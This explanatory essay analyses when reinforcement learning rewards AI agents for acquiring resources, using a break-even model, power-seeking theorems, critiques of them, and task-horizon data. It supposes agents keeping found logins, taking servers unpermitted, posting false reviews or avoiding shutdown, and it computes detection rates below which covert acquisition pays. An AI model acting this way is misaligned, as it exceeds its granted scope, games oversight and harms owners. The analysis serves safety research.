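# How longer tasks, persistent state and learning in deployment could make resource acquisition pay for AI agents

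## What it means for acquisition to pay in training

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, browsing the web and calling other programs, often over many steps. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an update makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. During a task, an agent may acquire resources that would be useful in later ones, such as a password, money or a file. Whether training rewards the agent for acquiring them depends on whether they remain available in later tasks, and on whether the scores from those tasks count towards the actions that acquired them.

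Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug in a company's billing software. While reading the configuration files, it finds a reusable login for the company's test database. The agent does not need the login for the fix, but it would speed up later work on the same software, and the agent could copy it into a notes file with a little extra effort.

If the developer wipes the environment when the task ends, the notes file disappears and nobody gains. If the file survives but the developer scores each task separately, the next tasks go better and whoever set them gains, but the copying gets no credit because the grader has already scored the bug fix. If the file survives and one score covers the bug fix and the tasks after it, the copying helps raise that score, so updates will tend to make it more common.

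The *payoff of acquisition* is the change in the reward that training credits to an agent when it acquires a resource, compared with not acquiring it. As an invented example, suppose the agent passes 60% of its tasks and earns 1 point for each pass. Copying the login lowers its chance of passing the current task by two percentage points, and having the login raises its chance on each later task to 80%. If the file is wiped between tasks, the expected payoff of copying is −0.02. If the file survives but each task is scored separately, the expected payoff is still −0.02, although the login is now useful. If the file survives and two later tasks share a score with the current one, the expected payoff is −0.02 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.38.

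### How reinforcement learning credits an action

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. For a language-model agent the policy is the model itself, with its numerical weights, and an action is a piece of text such as a command. The environment executes the command and returns an observation, and the agent acts again. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, which means that the environment has a true state and the agent sees only part of it. (The login may sit in a file that the agent never opens.)

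An *episode* is the set of actions that share in one reward calculation. *Reward* is the number that the grader assigns, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones scaled down if the developer so chooses. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), which trains a coding agent to use files as memory, writes the return in the standard way:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … up to the last turn.

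Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives ten turns later counts for about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. Training searches for the weights that give the highest expected return.

Many agent-training methods use a simpler scheme. *EPO* (2025), tested on text-based household and science simulations, gives a reward only on the last turn, 1 for success and 0 for failure. It applies no discount, and all turns in the task share the final result. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses a single reward at the end. Without a discount, delay doesn't reduce the reward for an action that helps only forty turns later.

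The update usually comes from a *policy gradient* method. The developer runs the agent many times and compares each run's return with an expected return, often the average over several attempts at the same task. The difference is the *advantage*, A. Each action a, taken after history h, contributes A × ∇log π(a | h) to the change in the weights, where π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gave to that action and ∇ marks the direction in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The update makes actions from better-than-expected attempts more likely and actions from worse ones less likely. The calculation includes only text that the agent wrote; *A Practitioner's Guide* masks out whatever the environment returned.

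On any single attempt, training doesn't distinguish actions that helped from actions that didn't. If the agent pointlessly copies a login and then happens to pass, the copying is reinforced as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Over many attempts, such accidents tend to cancel out, leaving each action reinforced according to its effect on the return. Copying a login into a file that is about to be deleted therefore gets no lasting reinforcement, and may be slightly discouraged because it takes effort.

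In pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, the model's predictions do not change the text that follows. Training therefore cannot reward a prediction for making later text easier to predict. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long analysis of whether training could produce models that feign good behaviour in order to gain power, notes that pretraining does push a model to use its internal computation at one word to prepare for later words. But that preparation stays inside the model and gains it nothing in the outside world. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help determine what it encounters next, so the consequences of those actions can affect its training.

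### What counts as acquisition

Acquisition means gaining access, compute, money, information or reputation beyond what the current step of a task requires. An agent can acquire the same kind of resource with or without authorisation.

| Kind | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent asks for and receives standing permission to edit a codebase it will maintain | The agent keeps a login that it found in a configuration file |
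| Compute | The agent reserves spare servers within its quota for next week's tests | The agent leaves its own programs running on a client's idle machines |
| Money | An agent that runs a shop holds back profit for stock, as the owner asked | The agent moves customer refunds into a balance it controls |
| Information | The agent saves notes on how the software fits together | The agent copies private customer records in case they prove useful |
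| Reputation | The agent earns a good seller rating by delivering on time | The agent posts false reviews of its own work |

Spending a granted budget on the job at hand is not acquisition. Suppose a user gives an agent $200 for a hotel room. When the agent books the room, it uses a resource for the current step. If it then spends the rest on a year's subscription to a travel-data service because that might help with later bookings, it has acquired something, and whether it was entitled to do so depends on the user's terms.

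OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, uses such terms. It calls for an agreed scope of autonomy that covers acceptable side effects, such as time or money spent and data or access required. A model that could do much better with a wider scope should ask for one, and may not widen the scope on its own even when the user would benefit. The document lists resource acquisition among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorisation and bars models from accumulating "compute, data, credentials, or other resources" as ends in themselves. It does not name reputation, though "other resources" could be read to include it.

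A rule of conduct does not by itself change the reward. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes a common kind of grader that runs tests on the final state of the environment and returns pass or fail, regardless of how the agent got there. Under such a grader, a repair gets a reward of 1 whether or not it relied on a stray login. Unless the developer also checks how the agent did the task, authorised and unauthorised acquisition earn the same reward when they help equally.

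### Three senses of "pays"

"Acquisition pays" can mean that acquisition raises training reward, helps the user, or serves one of the model's goals. From here on, it has the first meaning unless the text says otherwise.

Acquiring a resource can help the user, raise the training reward or serve the model's own goals, and it can easily do one of these without the others. The login saved in a surviving notes file helps the user even when training gives no reward for it. A sales agent whose grader counts sales could raise its reward by posting false reviews, which would harm customers. Carlsmith imagines a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, because that goal may score just as well in training. Such a model would have a use for resources long after the last reward that training counted.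 Carlsmith also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that training penalises the longer-term goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward within the ten minutes. The example shows that a model could learn such a goal but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

Training reward can also favour acquisition when no later task counts towards it. Carlsmith discusses the case of a supervisor who wants long-run profit and rewards an action today for what it seems likely to bring next year. Similarly, if the grader of the bug fix gives points for a saved login as good preparation, saving it earns reward even if the developer wipes the environment an hour later.

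### Longer episodes, lasting state and learning from deployment

Discussions of long-running agents often group together at least three changes, and a developer can make any of them without the others. First, episodes can become longer, so that more actions share one reward. A three-day software migration is a long episode, but all of the agent's state may still be wiped when it ends. Second, state can persist between tasks, so that files, memories and credentials carry over, even if each task takes five minutes and is scored separately. Third, a developer can update an agent using its work for real users, which could be as modest as training on ratings of single replies.

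For the login, a longer episode leaves more time in which it can prove useful before the wipe. Persistent state carries it past the end of the task. Deployment learning brings real accounts and real customers into the process that changes the agent, and it takes two forms that differ a good deal. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, captures both in one expression:

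(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights and s for everything the agent keeps outside them, such as memories and saved procedures. The experience available at stage n is e, and U is the procedure that turns it into an update. When the developer freezes the weights, only the stored state changes, and the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). All of the benchmark's own runs froze the weights and retained the state. Its 17 configurations went through 120 sequences of five linked assignments, and the best configuration completed 47.7% of the assignments.

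A state update can store the login itself, which the agent that holds the file can use at once and an administrator can delete. A weight update is unlikely to store that particular login, but it can strengthen the tendency to look for logins and keep them, and that tendency will be present wherever the developer deploys the new weights. Stored advice, such as a note that reads "check the configuration files for credentials first", works like a small change of policy. Persistent state is still weak evidence of learning. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that it lets work continue without showing that the agent has improved at it.

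### Why the usual arrangement confines acquisition to the task

In the standard arrangement, the developer puts the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of a software environment, with a fixed starting state. The agent attempts one task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer resets the sandbox before the next attempt. After training, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model.

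Published training methods mostly take the one-task episode for granted. *SAPO* (2026) defines an episode as a single task instance, with the outcome reward on completion. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* ends the episode when the agent signals that it has finished or runs out of turns. *Multiscale Policy Optimization* states a further assumption, that neither the mix of tasks nor the behaviour of the environment depends on the model's weights. A reset helps to make that true, because the next task starts from the same place whatever the agent did in the last one. A surviving login would break it, since the starting point would then depend on what an earlier version of the policy chose to save. (These are research papers, and it is an inference that the leading AI companies train their agents in much the same way.)

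Acquiring resources can still raise training reward substantially within a task. An agent that installs a debugger early, or finds a credential that the tests require, raises the final reward, which is credited to all its turns. A resource adds no reward after the last turn. After release, the agent may keep acquiring resources, and its users may benefit, but those gains don't increase any training reward while its weights are frozen.

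Calling something an episode does not guarantee that training ignores what comes after it. Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit a developer calls an episode, from the "incentivized episode", the stretch of time over which training actually penalises the model for failing to optimise. Resets are one reason people assume that the two match. To show how they can differ, he describes an agent that each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent chooses between 10 points and 11; if not, it chooses between 0 and 1. Either way, taking the point earns one more point that day, and Carlsmith's understanding, which he calls hazy, is that basic policy gradient methods learn to take it.

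Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran a test of this type on simple agents that played a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves, with the discount factor at zero so that only the present reward should matter. Some agents still learned to cooperate, including some trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. An agent that often cooperates tends to be in rounds where its earlier cooperation has raised the rewards, so Q-learning can rate cooperation as better than it is within any one round. In some runs the cooperation rate reached almost 90%. Population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and replaces the weakest with copies of the strongest, could produce the same result. These toy environments were very different from those of language-model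 agents, but the results show that the choice of algorithm can give actions credit for rewards beyond the declared boundary.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. When the notes file survives and makes later tasks easier, the incentive to save logins is present. Scoring each task separately may keep that incentive hidden from training, while a shared score is likely to reveal it. Whether a given agent then saves logins has to be tested by experiment. A reset between tasks removes the incentive across tasks, because no saved login survives to help with later ones. Separate scoring with surviving state only hides the incentive, and Krueger and colleagues revealed hidden incentives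 by changing the learning algorithm while keeping the rewards the same.

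## When a resource repays what it cost to get

When state survives between tasks and later tasks count toward the score, acquiring a resource can raise an agent's return, but often it won't. The login in the billing example easily raised the return because copying it took little effort and it helped a great deal afterwards. Suppose instead that a coding agent spends part of a task building a search tool for the company's codebase. The agent does worse on the current task and only slightly better on each later one. Whether the tool raises the agent's return depends on how many later tasks count, how likely the tool is to survive until each of them, and how far training discounts them.

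### The break-even condition

A simple model combines these quantities. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no data from a real training run stand behind it.

Let c be the reward that the agent gives up on the current task to acquire the resource, and b the reward that the resource adds to each later task. The resource survives from one task to the next with probability s and does not come back once lost. A check catches the acquisition with probability p, and the agent then receives a penalty of L, so the expected penalty is pL, which is normally zero for authorised acquisition. The credit window holds N later tasks, and training multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ for each task of delay.

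The resource reaches the first later task with probability s, and training counts that task's reward at γ, so the expected gain there is γsb. To help with the second later task, the resource has to survive twice, and training discounts the reward twice, which gives (γs)²b. The third contributes (γs)³b, and so on to the end of the window. Adding these up and subtracting the costs gives

payoff = b × [γs + (γs)² + … + (γs)ᴺ] − c − pL

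Acquisition pays when the payoff is above zero, that is, when

b × [γs + (γs)² + … + (γs)ᴺ] > c + pL

The bracketed term is the number of later tasks, adjusted for loss and discounting. It equals N when γs = 1, and γs(1 − (γs)ᴺ)/(1 − γs) otherwise. Without a penalty, acquiring the resource gives a net gain once this term exceeds c/b.

Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, and the search tool lowers the chance of passing the current task by ten percentage points but raises the chance of passing each later task by two. Then c = 0.1, b = 0.02, and the bracket has to exceed 5.

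| γs | Expected penalty pL | Later tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Never pays |

At γs = 1, the tool repays its cost after five later tasks and brings a gain from the sixth. At γs = 0.9, it takes eight later tasks to repay the cost, because seven are worth only about 4.7 undiscounted tasks and eight are worth about 5.1. At γs = 0.8, the tool never repays its cost, because even an endless run of later tasks is worth only 4 undiscounted ones.

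As N grows without limit, the bracket approaches γs/(1 − γs), and acquisition is worthwhile if γs exceeds c/(b + c). This threshold is about 0.83 for the search tool. It is about 0.09 for the login, where c is 0.02 and b, the gain on each later task, is 0.2. In a long enough sequence without discounting, copying the login would be worthwhile even if the notes file vanished nine times out of ten between tasks. Occasional wipes could make the search tool not worthwhile but would hardly affect whether the login is worth copying.

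The discount factor and the survival probability enter the condition only as a product, so a tool that always survives, with γ = 0.9, gives the agent the same expected return as one that survives 90% of the time without discounting. The two cases are quite different for the user, because the tool that always survives keeps helping and only the agent's credit for that help shrinks.

Developers who discount usually do so per turn, and a per-turn factor close to 1 can be low per task. Over a task of 40 turns, a factor of 0.99 per turn becomes about 0.67 per task, which is too low for the search tool ever to be worth acquiring. The per-turn factor would have to exceed roughly 0.9955 for the tool to be worthwhile. If a developer applied a method without discounting, such as *EPO*, to whole task sequences, only survival and the length of the credit window would limit the payoff.

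The penalty of 0.025 could be a 5% chance of losing half a point when the agent acquires the tool. If the agent faces a risk in every task while it holds the resource, the expected loss reduces the per-task benefit b instead. An expected loss of 0.01 per task would halve the tool's benefit and double the number of effective tasks needed to 10. At γs = 0.9 the bracket never exceeds 9, so the tool's total benefit would never outweigh what the agent gave up to get it. A small recurring risk can therefore reduce the value of acquiring a resource more than a larger risk that the agent faces only once.

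Several assumptions keep the arithmetic short:

- The resource helps equally with every later task, needs no upkeep and doesn't grow.
- Its chance of surviving is the same each time and doesn't depend on what the agent does.
- Acquiring it leaves the later tasks themselves unchanged.
- The agent considers one resource at a time, so a second tool doesn't reduce the value of the first.

Growth is probably the most important omission, since money can earn more money. At γs = 0.8, acquisition is never worthwhile if the benefit stays constant, but it would become worthwhile after 19 later tasks if the benefit rose by 6% with each one. Diminishing returns make acquisition less worthwhile, since a second copy of the same login adds almost nothing.

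### Why acquisition pays most at the start

A resource is worth less the later an agent acquires it in a task sequence, because fewer tasks remain to benefit. In a sequence of 50 tasks that share one score, with γs = 1 and no penalty, building the search tool during the first task benefits 49 later tasks and has a payoff of 0.88. The payoff falls to 0.02 if the agent builds the tool during task 44 and to zero during task 45. If the agent builds it during the last task, it loses the full 0.1. With γs = 0.9, the payoff on the first task is only about 0.08, and it is negative after task 42.

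If the agent can build the tool only once, it gains nothing by waiting, because each delay leaves one fewer task for the tool to help with. The highest return comes from investing at the start, using the investment in the middle and making no new investments near the end.

Experimenters can check whether an agent acquires fewer resources as a sequence of tasks nears its end. It should do so if it has learned to acquire them because the later benefit outweighs the effort, and if it can tell how far through the sequence it is. If it acquires just as much on the last task, it may have learned a simpler habit of acquiring resources however many tasks remain, or it may be preparing for tasks whose results never counted in training.

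The pattern changes when the agent doesn't know when the sequence will end. Suppose each task has a 10% chance of being the last. This acts like an added risk of losing the resource, so γs falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the search tool is never worth acquiring. If γs starts at 1, it falls only to 0.9, and the tool is equally worth acquiring at every point in the sequence because the expected future is the same from each.

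### A payoff that training may not find

The net gain from acquiring a resource can be so small that training takes a very long time to reinforce acquisition, because scores on single tasks are noisy. A pass-or-fail reward with a 50% pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for such a reward. Suppose the reward on every task has this standard deviation and is independent of the others, and that γs = 1 with no penalty.

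The total reward on N later tasks then has a standard deviation of 0.5√N. Averaged over n sequences, it has a standard error, or typical error in the average, of 0.5√N/√n. The gain from building the search tool is 0.02N − 0.1. The two are equal when

n = 0.25N / (0.02N − 0.1)²

| Later tasks in the credit window | Gain from acquiring | Sequences until the standard error equals the gain |
|---|---|---|
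| 5 | 0 | Never |
| 6 | 0.02 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 250 |
| 20 | 0.30 | About 56 |
| 50 | 0.90 | About 15 |

Lengthening the window from 6 later tasks to 50 multiplies the gain by 45 but the noise by less than 3. Although each long sequence has more tasks, the 15 or so long sequences contain fewer than 800 tasks in total, compared with 26,250 in the 3,750 short ones.

These figures understate how many sequences the learner needs, for several reasons. An average whose standard error equals the gain still has the wrong sign about one time in six, and halving the standard error takes four times as many sequences. The calculation also leaves out the noise in the current task, which would raise 3,750 to 4,375, and assumes that the return without the tool is already known. If the tasks in a sequence tend to succeed or fail together, the noise is greater. If they always did, the counts would be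 22,500 sequences at N = 6 and about 770 at N = 50. Only sequences in which the agent builds the tool are informative about building it, so an agent that builds it 1% of the time would need 375,000 sequences to produce 3,750 examples.

The loss from acquiring a resource can become detectable in training much sooner. If the developer scores tasks separately, the loss of 0.1 equals the standard error after 25 tasks. An agent might therefore quickly learn not to build tools under separate scoring, then take thousands of sequences to unlearn this when the developer introduces a short shared window.

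In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive just above the break-even point is present but hard to reveal. That offers limited reassurance, because policy gradient updates move the weights a little on every batch, even when the evidence isn't statistically significant. Over a long enough run, a small consistent push can outweigh the random ones. Developers also try to reduce noise, for example by training a second network to predict later rewards, and anything that helps the agent learn useful long-range behaviour will also help it learn to acquire resources.

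### Optimal policies and open options

The break-even condition takes the benefit b as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give a general reason why some positions are useful for many different rewards. They study environments with a finite number of states, where a reward function assigns a number to each state. An *optimal policy* is one that gets the highest possible discounted return. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions.

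They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there on:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, no longer the survival probability. R(s) is the reward for being in that state, V*(s, γ) is the best return available from it, and the average runs over the reward functions under consideration. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front turns a total into something like a reward per step. (Attainable utility preservation, a training method, penalises an agent for changing a closely related quantity.)

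If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its current state has a power of 2/3, which is the expected value of the higher of two random draws. If the agent can visit the second state but must come straight back, the power is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0 and falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because over a long run the agent can collect the second state's reward only every other step, even when it is the better one.

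The central argument relies on swapping rewards between states. Suppose every state reachable by going left has a matching state reachable by going right, and going right also leads to others. If a reward function favours going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours going right. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right, so at least as many rearrangements of the same rewards favour right as favour left.

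Turner and colleagues prove that right does at least as well as left for every discount factor (γ) from 0 to 1, but whether it does strictly better can depend on the discount factor. At γ = 0, an optimal policy considers only the next state, so options further ahead add nothing, and the two directions are equally likely to be optimal if rewards are identically distributed. For discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, the extra options can make right more likely to be optimal, provided that at least one of them is uniquely best for some reward function.

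A second set of results covers γ = 1, taken to mean maximising average reward per step over an endless run. That average depends on where the agent ends up. Optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of final states or cycles and to avoid any single state they can't leave, such as shutdown. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other endings possible. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to screens, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

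Average reward over an endless run gives no weight to what the agent gives up once to acquire a resource. The same is true of c in the break-even model when γs = 1 and N has no limit, because any finite c is eventually recovered. A window of six tasks is far from that limit. The results at γ = 1 therefore describe the case in which c no longer matters, and they don't show how quickly training would approach that case as developers lengthen the window.

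The proofs also don't cover resource accumulation. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies near γ = 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They show that an action which strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1, but they leave open how far the corresponding results about optimal behaviour carry over to those discount factors. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so moving to a more powerful position isn't always worthwhile.

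In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers agents that maximise the expected value of a final outcome. Suppose a position would widen the range of achievable outcome probabilities in every direction. Any such agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a sufficiently small risk of a bad result to reach that position.

The break-even condition determines how small the chance of detection must be for a given reward. With 20 later tasks, γs = 0.9 and a loss of 1 point if detected, building the search tool without permission increases the agent's expected reward as long as the chance of detection is below about 5.8%.

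Tarsney thinks that money, energy and compute come close to expanding an agent's abilities in every respect, though he grants that this idealises them. Most real choices involve trading some abilities for others, and then nobody can say which option gives the agent more power without knowing its goals. In one of his examples, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

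With ten outcomes, an agent that objects to only one of them gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that wants only one of them gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. He proves that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. In training, however, the developer specifies the reward, so experimenters can measure the value of a particular login or tool for a particular set of tasks.

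### From optimal policies to trained agents

A trained agent is not necessarily optimal, and its goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the argument to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as its own reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

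In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. That training could have taught the agent either to seek the coin or to run to the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the proof, the agent starts in a new state, where it can shut down or continue. Training never visited the states that follow, so their rewards can be rearranged freely and still be consistent with training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly by returning to them.

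If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of these repeatable states gives a new goal. The new goal favours carrying on if the discount factor is high enough for the repeated visits to count as more than one visit in total. With n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, which is half for n = 1 and 90% for n = 9.

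The discount factor, γ, determines which states qualify. Suppose the agent could either be shut down at the next step or reach a rewarding state ten steps after that and stay there. The later rewards are worth more than one immediate visit only if γ exceeds about 0.84 per step. As γ rises towards 1, more distant states qualify and n grows. This trade-off resembles the break-even condition, with delay replacing the cost and repeated visits replacing the later tasks.

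Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly, and the result needs all of them:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new state back to any state that it saw in training.

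The assumption of equal odds is the hardest to accept. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training in CoinRun. So does a goal that adds an arbitrary bonus for some screen the agent has never seen, but nobody has shown that training is as likely to produce that goal. The last assumption also fits language-model agents poorly, because a new company's codebase has much in common with those in training. It also matters that the reward for shutdown is given only once. Turner and colleagues let a terminal state give reward at every step, and under that convention swapping the rewards would not always change the agent's choice.

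Unlike the break-even condition, the result concerns what an agent might do after training if it has a goal that extends beyond the episode. It doesn't imply that avoiding shutdown or gathering resources ever raised the agent's training reward.

### Which objections reach the simple model

The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and sharpens the case against the counting arguments in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He disputes the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. The break-even condition does not imply that claim, but several of his points bear on how much we can conclude from it.

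He separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In his view, the theorems mostly establish something weaker than the third claim, such as a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown.

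This objection is valid against anyone who treats the break-even condition as a forecast of takeover. A search tool that yields a net benefit after six tasks is no evidence that the agent will go on to seize the company's servers, especially since additional resources tend to add less and less. The simple model also leaves out whether an agent will pursue a resource that is useful to it, and the noise calculation gives one reason why training may not teach it to do so.

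The objections to counting states don't apply to the simple model. Thorstad, for example, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Anyone who accepts this can easily fix shutdown avoidance by offering agents a Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value Dreamland much like shutdown, but that concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

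He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that hypothetical rearrangements of those values don't affect its behaviour. For example, he could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the values he gives these four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't make him likely to commit it.

Both points weaken the step from Turner and colleagues' theorem to predictions about real agents. They weaken Krakovna and Kramar's argument at least as much, because their fraction counts every goal as equally likely. The simple model uses one fixed reward function, so it doesn't count goals. Splitting each later task in two would double N but halve b, leaving the total gain about the same. Experimenters could estimate b directly by giving the search tool to some agents and not others.

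A further objection, which Thorstad raises against a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. In the model, an agent moves resources between regions of a universe, unspent resources carry forward to the next step, and nothing is discounted. If the agent cares about a region only up to some limit, and can gain more than that by using the region's resources elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes something from that region. The break-even condition is similar, since it also compares a bounded loss with accumulated gains. Thorstad replies that designers set how much the agent cares about a region, and could set it high.

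That reply applies here too. The simple model doesn't establish that c is small or that s is close to 1. Developers influence every quantity in it, and a full reset makes s zero, so acquisition is no longer worthwhile. Thorstad also asks whether a supposed threat would survive a simple technical fix, and this one would not survive a full reset. But a reset has a drawback here that it doesn't have in Dreamland, because the saved files and tools that make acquisition worthwhile in training are often the ones that make an agent more useful to its owner. How often acquisition will be worthwhile therefore depends on what developers choose to keep, which the model can't predict.

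He also argues that the theorems treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. He distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system works out internally, which may be far richer. The break-even condition concerns only what training rewards, so a simple model of reward is appropriate there, though it would describe the agent's thinking poorly.

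On moral understanding, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence about how thousands of rewarded attempts at something far less shocking, such as keeping a leftover login, would change a model's weights.

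An agent's scruples can still affect which behaviours training reinforces. If an agent never keeps a stray login, training cannot reinforce keeping one, however useful the login would have been. This barrier does not apply to authorised acquisition, because a well-behaved agent has no reason to avoid building the search tool.

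## What multi-day tasks change

A longer task gives an agent more steps in which to use what it acquires. Suppose a developer only lengthens the tasks, still giving each one a single score and wiping the environment and the agent's memory at the end. Later steps of the same task then take the place of later tasks in the break-even condition. If an agent finds a login ten minutes into a one-hour job, it can use the login for 50 minutes. On a four-day job, it can use the login for almost four days, and all the work the login speeds up counts towards the same score.

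### Two hours of preparation

Suppose a coding agent can spend two hours building a cache, which stores intermediate results so that the agent doesn't have to compute them again. Alternatively, it could spend the two hours getting a fifth server for its tests when it already has four. Assume that either one makes the rest of the work 25% faster. (The numbers are invented, and the hours are the agent's running time, which can differ a lot from the time a person would need.)

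In a four-hour task, the agent has two hours left after building the cache. Working 25% faster, it does 2.5 hours' worth of work in that time, which is 1.5 hours' worth less than it would have done without the cache. In a four-day task, it has 94 of its 96 hours left and does 117.5 hours' worth of work, a gain of 21.5.

More generally, preparation that takes d hours and multiplies the agent's speed by k increases the work done in a task of T hours when

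(T − d) × k > T, which is the same as T > dk/(k − 1).

| Speed-up from two hours' preparation | Work done in four hours | Work done in four days | Task length needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 4 hours' worth | 96 hours' worth | |
| 10% | 2.2 | 103.4 | 22 hours |
| 25% | 2.5 | 117.5 | 10 hours |
| 100% | 4 | 188 | 4 hours |

A speed-up of about 2.1% makes up for the time the agent spends acquiring resources in the four-day task, but in the four-hour task the agent would have to double its speed.

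Getting more work done raises the reward only if it changes the grade. Suppose the four-day task takes 100 hours at the agent's normal speed. Without the cache, the agent runs out of time and fails. With it, the agent finishes in 82 hours and passes. If the task takes only 80 hours at normal speed, the agent passes either way, and the cache doesn't raise a pass-or-fail grade. With discounting, the cache still helps, because an earlier pass is worth more. At 20 turns an hour and γ = 0.999 per turn, a pass after 80 hours is worth about 0.20 at the start of the task. With the cache, the agent passes after 66 hours, which is worth about 0.27. If a developer penalizes the agent for the time or tokens it uses, the agent has a similar reason to prepare.

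A longer task also gives people more time to notice unauthorised acquisition. If the agent took the fifth server without permission, and each hour of use carried a 1% chance of detection, the total chance of detection would be about 2% over the remaining two hours of the short task and 61% over the remaining 94 hours of the long one. Where somebody is monitoring, longer tasks therefore favour authorised preparation more clearly than unauthorised preparation.

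### Task time horizons

Most of the evidence that agents can handle longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% task time horizon is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that METR expects the model to complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled contractors to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time humans take.

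Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that they have recently grown about tenfold a year, or doubled about every 3.6 months.

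In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It added much longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially but that models do worse when a task calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

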